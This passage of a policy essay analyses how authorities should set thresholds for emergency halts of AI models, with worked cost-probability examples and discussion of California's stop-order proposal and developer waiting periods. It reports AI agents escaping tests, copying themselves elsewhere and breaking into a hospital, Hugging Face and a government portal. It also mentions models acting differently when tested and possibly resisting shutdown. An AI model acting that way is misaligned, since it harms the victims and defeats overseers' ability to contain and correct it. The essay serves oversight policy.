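WHO went on declaring emergencies after the dispute over the 2009 pandemic, but a legislature could easily abolish a new AI certifier. Suppose that a full halt costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if the emergency is real. The certifier should then call a halt if the probability of a real emergency is above 20 percent. Now suppose that another, equally serious emergency is sure to follow, and that nobody will listen to the certifier then if it raises a false alarm now. A false alarm would forfeit the 80 that the later halt would have saved, which raises the threshold to 56 percent (100 / 180). If a false alarm has only a one in ten chance of ruining the certifier, the expected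 loss is 8 and the threshold is 26 percent. Fear of being discredited therefore justifies a long wait only if ruin is likely. A legislature might well also abolish a certifier that kept quiet before a disaster.

Halting one developer achieves less if its rivals carry on. If there is a 60 percent chance that a competitor would soon cause the same catastrophe anyway, the halt prevents an average loss of 40 instead of 100, and the threshold for a halt rises from 20 to 50 percent. This is a serious objection to halting one developer because its model is too capable, but it has little force when agents are breaking into a hospital, because stopping them protects the hospital whatever other companies do. The objection also weakens if a certifier can stop every developer that meets the same trigger. OpenAI has called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose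 out to faster ones.

How soon better evidence arrives depends on its kind. Investigators can often read an agent's logs within days. Evidence about what malicious users could do with a model takes much longer to gather, and the biology trial described earlier appeared seven months after the declaration it might have informed. Somani and colleagues add that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so another month of testing may settle less than the certifier hopes.

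Sometimes the better evidence that a decision-maker waits for is the harm itself. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to accept outside audits and build a "kill switch". In his veto message, quoted in a 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis, Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies in September 2026 how to require a kill switch after all, following several cyberattacks by AI agents. Those attacks were part of the evidence that changed his mind, though the veto may still have been right, since a bill can have the right aim and be badly drafted.

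The two arguments suit different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. The case for declaring early is strongest when the measure is temporary and causes little disruption, such as cutting an agent off from the internet, while the case for waiting is strongest for a long halt to a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Separate thresholds for light and heavy measures

Suppose a developer's agents may have escaped from a test and will do 200 units of damage if they have. Cutting the agents off from the internet costs 1 and would prevent only half of the damage, because some of them would already have copied themselves elsewhere. Halting the model everywhere costs another 20 and would prevent the other half. Each measure would prevent a loss of 100, so the light measure is worth taking if the probability of escape is above 1 percent, and the halt if it is above 20 percent.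 The table shows the average total of costs and damage.

| Probability that the agents have escaped | Do nothing | Light measure only | Light measure and full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5%** | **1** | 1.5 | 21 |
| **5%** | 10 | **6** | 21 |
| **15%** | 30 | **16** | 21 |
| **30%** | 60 | 31 | **21** |

At 5 percent, the certifier should cut off the agents but leave the model running. If one alarm triggered both measures, its threshold would be 10.5 percent (21 / 200). The certifier would then wrongly do nothing at 5 percent and wrongly halt the model at 15 percent.

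A halt is harder to justify when lighter measures work better. If the certifier could also track down half of the escaped copies without stopping the model, the halt would prevent a loss of only 50, and its threshold would double to 40 percent. Developers that don't want a state to halt their models therefore have a good reason to make lighter measures more effective.

The name of the light measure also matters. Suppose falsely declaring an "emergency" does 10 units of damage to the certifier's credibility. If the certifier has to declare an emergency just to cut off the agents, the threshold for cutting them off rises from 1 to 10 percent (11 / 110), and a 5 percent chance of a real emergency is no longer enough. Issuing a plain "containment notice", without declaring an emergency, would probably damage credibility much less if it proved unnecessary.

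Zhang and colleagues describe several systems of this kind. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI has "yellow lines", at which a developer adds protection and oversight, and "red lines", at which it may have to restrict development or release. Chinese regulators also used a light measure in early 2026, when the AI agent OpenClaw spread quickly through companies and local governments. They restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security concerns, without waiting for a catastrophe.

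Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers to maintain such policies. Regular tests would reduce missed alarms, and agreeing on the response beforehand would shorten the delay. They also recommend experiments that measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, which should prevent some false alarms about information anyone can find online. But developers would still run many of the tests. Of 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not published one.

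Graded measures can also let decision-makers avoid the most drastic one, as WHO's middle grade may have done for Ebola in 2014. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. METR's policy director worried that giving up yes-or-no thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single increase seems to call for a halt. One remedy is to set the threshold for a halt at the same time as the lower thresholds, and to require the certifier to state at each review how far the evidence falls below it.

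### Declarations that lapse

A provisional declaration reduces the loss from a false alarm by keeping the halt short unless the danger is confirmed. Suppose the full halt in the example lasts 20 weeks, with a loss of 1 a week. A certifier could instead halt the model for two weeks while investigators determine whether the danger is real, and continue for the other 18 weeks only if it is. The loss is 2 for certain and another 18 if the danger is real. Compared with never acting, this provisional halt is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2.4 percent (2 / 82), whereas the full halt needs a probability above 20 percent. If restarting the model after a false alarm adds a loss of 5, the threshold for the provisional halt rises to 8 percent.

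The certifier could also investigate for two weeks while the model keeps running. The rule for waiting given earlier still applies, with the cost of the provisional halt in place of the full cost:

halt provisionally if d > 2 × (1 − p) / p

Here d is the extra damage that a two-week delay would cause. At a probability of 15 percent, the provisional halt is better if d is above 11. At 5 percent, d has to be above 38, which is nearly half of what the full halt could save. So even a provisional halt that does little harm is hard to justify on weak evidence unless the danger is growing quickly.

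The Cato Institute's proposal for state emergency powers over AI relies on such a lapse. A governor could act quickly, but the declaration would end unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list which emergency tools apply to AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as taking private property. The institute cites Pennsylvania, where voters in 2021 limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

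This protects well against a false alarm that nobody wants to withdraw, because the declaration ends without the governor having to act. But a true alarm may lapse too. California's governor announced the shutdown proposal on 18 November 2026, and legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. A 14-day declaration made on 18 November would have expired on 2 December, unless somebody had called the legislature back early. Legislators are also better placed to judge whether a halt's benefits outweigh its harms than whether a model has copied itself to another server. A law could let a provisional halt continue until the legislature can first vote, up to a fixed limit, if independent investigators confirm the danger in the meantime.

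Provisional declarations will also produce many false alarms. If a certifier issues 50 of them, each with about a 3 percent chance of being a real emergency, it should expect one or two to be real. That may be an excellent policy, but critics will point to the 48 or so false alarms. Unless the certifier publishes the probability each time, people will reasonably conclude that it can't tell when there is an emergency.

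### Published triggers and evidence

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. They advise governments and developers to agree on a definition of such incidents and on criteria for detecting them, and developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures. They also want governments to consider making reports of risks mandatory and to protect whistleblowers. These measures mainly target missed and late alarms, though a shared definition would also help show which alarms were false. Governments and developers would still have to agree on how strong the evidence must be.

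A trigger agreed in advance lets people who disagree about the danger settle on a response. Zhang and colleagues credit the AI policy researcher Holden Karnofsky with this argument for "if-then commitments", under which a developer promises specific protections if a model shows a certain ability. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away can accept the promise because they do not expect to have to act on it soon. Setting the trigger in advance also makes it harder to accuse the certifier of inventing an emergency, because the condition was public before anyone knew which company would meet it.

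The Cato Institute wants objective triggers for a different reason. It fears that public alarm will make emergency powers over AI seem normal before an emergency occurs, and it cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Under its proposal, a technical body independent of the developer would have to make findings about a specific kind of incident, such as AI disrupting the power grid. Public anxiety or a developer's unverified internal warning would not be enough.

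Such a rule would prevent many false alarms, but it would also delay valid ones, as laws that wait for confirmed harm do. The developer's internal warning may be the best evidence available for weeks. The institute replies that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true only if the independent body can report within hours or the governor can act before then. A better rule might let a developer's own warning justify a containment notice and an immediate investigation, and require independent findings only for a full halt.

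Precise triggers encourage evasion. If the trigger is a test score of 40, a developer has a reason to stop testing at 39. Vague triggers let the certifier choose its interpretation after seeing the result. Combining a fixed condition with a general one, such as "a score of 40, or other evidence of equal weight", can reduce both problems if the certifier must publish its reasons whenever it relies on the general condition.

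The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might build a model that passes the highest. These estimates could shorten decision delay further, because a certifier that expects a model to reach a tier in March can book testers in January. However, the code is voluntary, and the estimates come from the developers themselves.

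Publishing the evidence behind a declaration helps outsiders judge it, as WHO's explanation of its 2026 Ebola declaration did. With AI this can be dangerous, because describing how a model broke into a system could help someone else do the same. The certifier could immediately publish the name of the trigger, its probability estimate and the kind of evidence it has, and withhold technical details until the weakness is fixed.

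### Keeping fact-finding apart from declaring

One body can find the facts while another decides what to do about them. If the same people do both, they may play down the danger because they dislike the remedy, as members of WHO's Emergency Committee seem to have done in 2019. A technical body could report a 10 percent chance that a model has escaped, and elected officials could then decide whether that is enough to justify a halt. If the halt proved unnecessary, people could ask separately whether the estimate was careless and whether the threshold was too low.

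The investigators need to be independent of the developer. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under California's proposal, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lack independence or expertise. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies, so that a company could not hire the most lenient one.

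This would reduce the pressure to miss dangers, but it could create pressure to confirm false alarms. An auditor whose licence depends on state officials may hesitate to contradict them after they have publicly ordered a halt. A separate licensing board with fixed terms would help, as would requiring auditors to file their probability estimates before officials announce a decision.

Splitting the work also adds a handover, and each body can blame the other for the delay. A law could require a first estimate, however rough, within perhaps 24 hours, and let officials take a light measure without one. The developer's cooperation also matters. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who argues that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their own safety commitments. If he is right, investigators who rely on documents the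 developer chooses to provide may find very little.

### Reviews after every alarm

A certifier will have few full emergencies to learn from, so it needs to learn as much as possible from each alarm. In California's proposal, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown order, identify lessons and update its guidance. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, which look for failures without punishing the people involved, because staff are more honest when they don't fear for their jobs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest regular exercises that simulate past incidents and close calls.

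If officials reviewed only the orders they issued, they would learn about false alarms but almost nothing about missed ones. A certifier that examined three mistaken shutdowns and no missed emergencies would learn to raise its threshold, whether or not the threshold was too low. The reviews should therefore include cases in which the evidence came close to a trigger but nobody declared an emergency. For example, a certifier could select the ten strongest cases each year in which it made no declaration.

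Blameless review is hard to combine with legal liability. In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. A company facing such a lawsuit will be careful about what its engineers tell a state review. The EU's code partly addresses this by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. A state could likewise bar courts from using what staff say in a review as evidence, but still let prosecutors get the same facts from logs.

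Reviews can also build the record of probabilities that WHO lacks. The certifier might make only one declaration in five years, but it could predict many smaller events, such as whether a model will get past a new safeguard in next month's tests. If those predictions proved well calibrated, governments would have some reason to believe the probability it gave in an emergency. Such a record would be better evidence than a reputation based on one famous case, although skill at predicting tests may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

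### Waiting periods that hold the danger still

Speed and credibility conflict mostly because the danger grows while the certifier collects evidence. If a developer keeps a new model out of use until the tests are finished, the certifier can demand strong evidence without letting the danger grow.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described this as a first step towards slowing *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. He also postponed the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow more time for security and alignment work. Amodei said that no security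 incident had prompted the delay.

A routine waiting period cannot be a false alarm, because the certifier is not claiming that the model is dangerous. It therefore doesn't harm the certifier's credibility, however often the tests find nothing. But it delays every model, including the harmless ones. Suppose a two-week wait causes a loss of 1, the tests find half of all dangerous models, and finding one prevents a net loss of 80 (a halt prevents a loss of 100 but causes a loss of 20). The wait is then worthwhile if more than 2.5 percent of new models are dangerous and nobody would otherwise have found the danger in time.

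Fourteen days may also be too short. OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to believing that Astra had reached its Critical level, and about 54 days to discover that an agent had broken into an Australian government portal. The wait restricts only one use of the model. Agents can still break out during testing, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and a thief can still copy the weights.

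The larger gap is that the model does not have to pass a test before day 15, so the period ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. Business Standard notes that developers have no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Anthropic also decides for itself which models advance the state of the art, and it can drop the experiment if competitors do not follow. To make the experiment part of a trigger system, Anthropic would have to name the tests in advance, let an outside body see the results, and keep the model out of this research until that body reports.

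In an essay published the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed something closer to a trigger. They want society to limit how far AI systems can exceed human intelligence, and to require safeguards before a system crosses each successive threshold. The decision would then come before the danger appears, when waiting does the least harm. But there is no agreed way to measure the gap between human and machine intelligence, so a certifier could not yet tell whether a system was about to cross a threshold.

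### California's proposed stop orders

California's proposal uses most of these designs at once. The Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an account by Anadolu Agency, describes the procedure for stop orders:

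1. State officials may order a developer to stop a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it.
2. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime.
3. Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and must withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed.
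4. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates.

California would act only if the developer could not or would not contain the danger itself, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. A complete shutdown would be a last resort. Developers would prepare ways to stop training, disable agents and restrict access, in coordination with the cloud companies that run the models. Independent testers would check regularly that a model could not resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

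Letting the order take effect before a court rules removes what could be the longest part of the decision delay, but the developer then bears the cost of a false alarm until a judge intervenes. A company that wins in court three weeks later does not get those weeks of business back, so the scheme's credibility may depend on how quickly courts can hear a challenge. Compensating developers for mistaken orders would be fairer and would give officials a reason to be careful, though it might make them too cautious if the money came from their own agency's budget.

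Officials may be able to meet the "compelling evidence" standard even when loss of control is unlikely, because the wording covers a *risk* as well as a threat. If they have compelling evidence that the chance of losing control is 10 percent, and 10 percent counts as a serious risk, they may issue an order. But if a court reads the phrase to mean that loss of control must be more likely than not, officials will be unable to issue one at 40 percent, even though a full halt was clearly justified at that probability in the earlier example. Legislators could prevent this dispute by stating a probability, or by telling officials to weigh the likely harm against the harm each measure would itself do.

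Requiring officials to let the developer act first avoids unnecessary orders, since the developer usually knows best how to stop its own model. It can also cause delay, because someone has to establish that the developer has failed or refused to act. A short deadline would help, because officials could treat silence after it passed as a refusal.

A stop order is least useful against a danger that nobody has noticed or that has already spread. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face six days after it ended, so a stop order could not have prevented it. Officials can order a company to switch off its own computers, but Al Bayan reports that the agency concedes it is difficult to disable models already running on servers outside the developer's control.

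Changes to incident reports may matter more for missed and late alarms. Critics want SB 53's reporting threshold lowered to cover break-ins like those of 2026. The agency recommends expanding the reports and shortening the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk. If the damage from an incident doubled every three days, it would grow 32-fold in 15 days but only 1.6-fold in 48 hours. But early reports contain more mistakes, and if a state punished companies for errors in a 48-hour report, they would soon have lawyers write the reports to protect themselves.

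The agency also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI to develop more capable AI, and developers to disclose how much computing power they devote to it. A cap is a drastic measure, possibly more disruptive than halting one model, and it would need its own trigger, for which the disclosures could supply an indicator. But a rise in computing power shows only that a company is automating more of its research, not that the research has become dangerous, so it is a better reason to investigate than to impose a cap.

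All of this needs legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly. Newsom has called on Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, although in September CalMatters described federal regulation as unlikely. A national law would cover developers outside California, weakening the objection that rivals would keep working during a halt.

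Even national rules would leave a gap, because the people in danger may live in another country. After the breach of the Australian portal, a prompt report to Sacramento would have helped only if someone there had passed it on to Services Australia.
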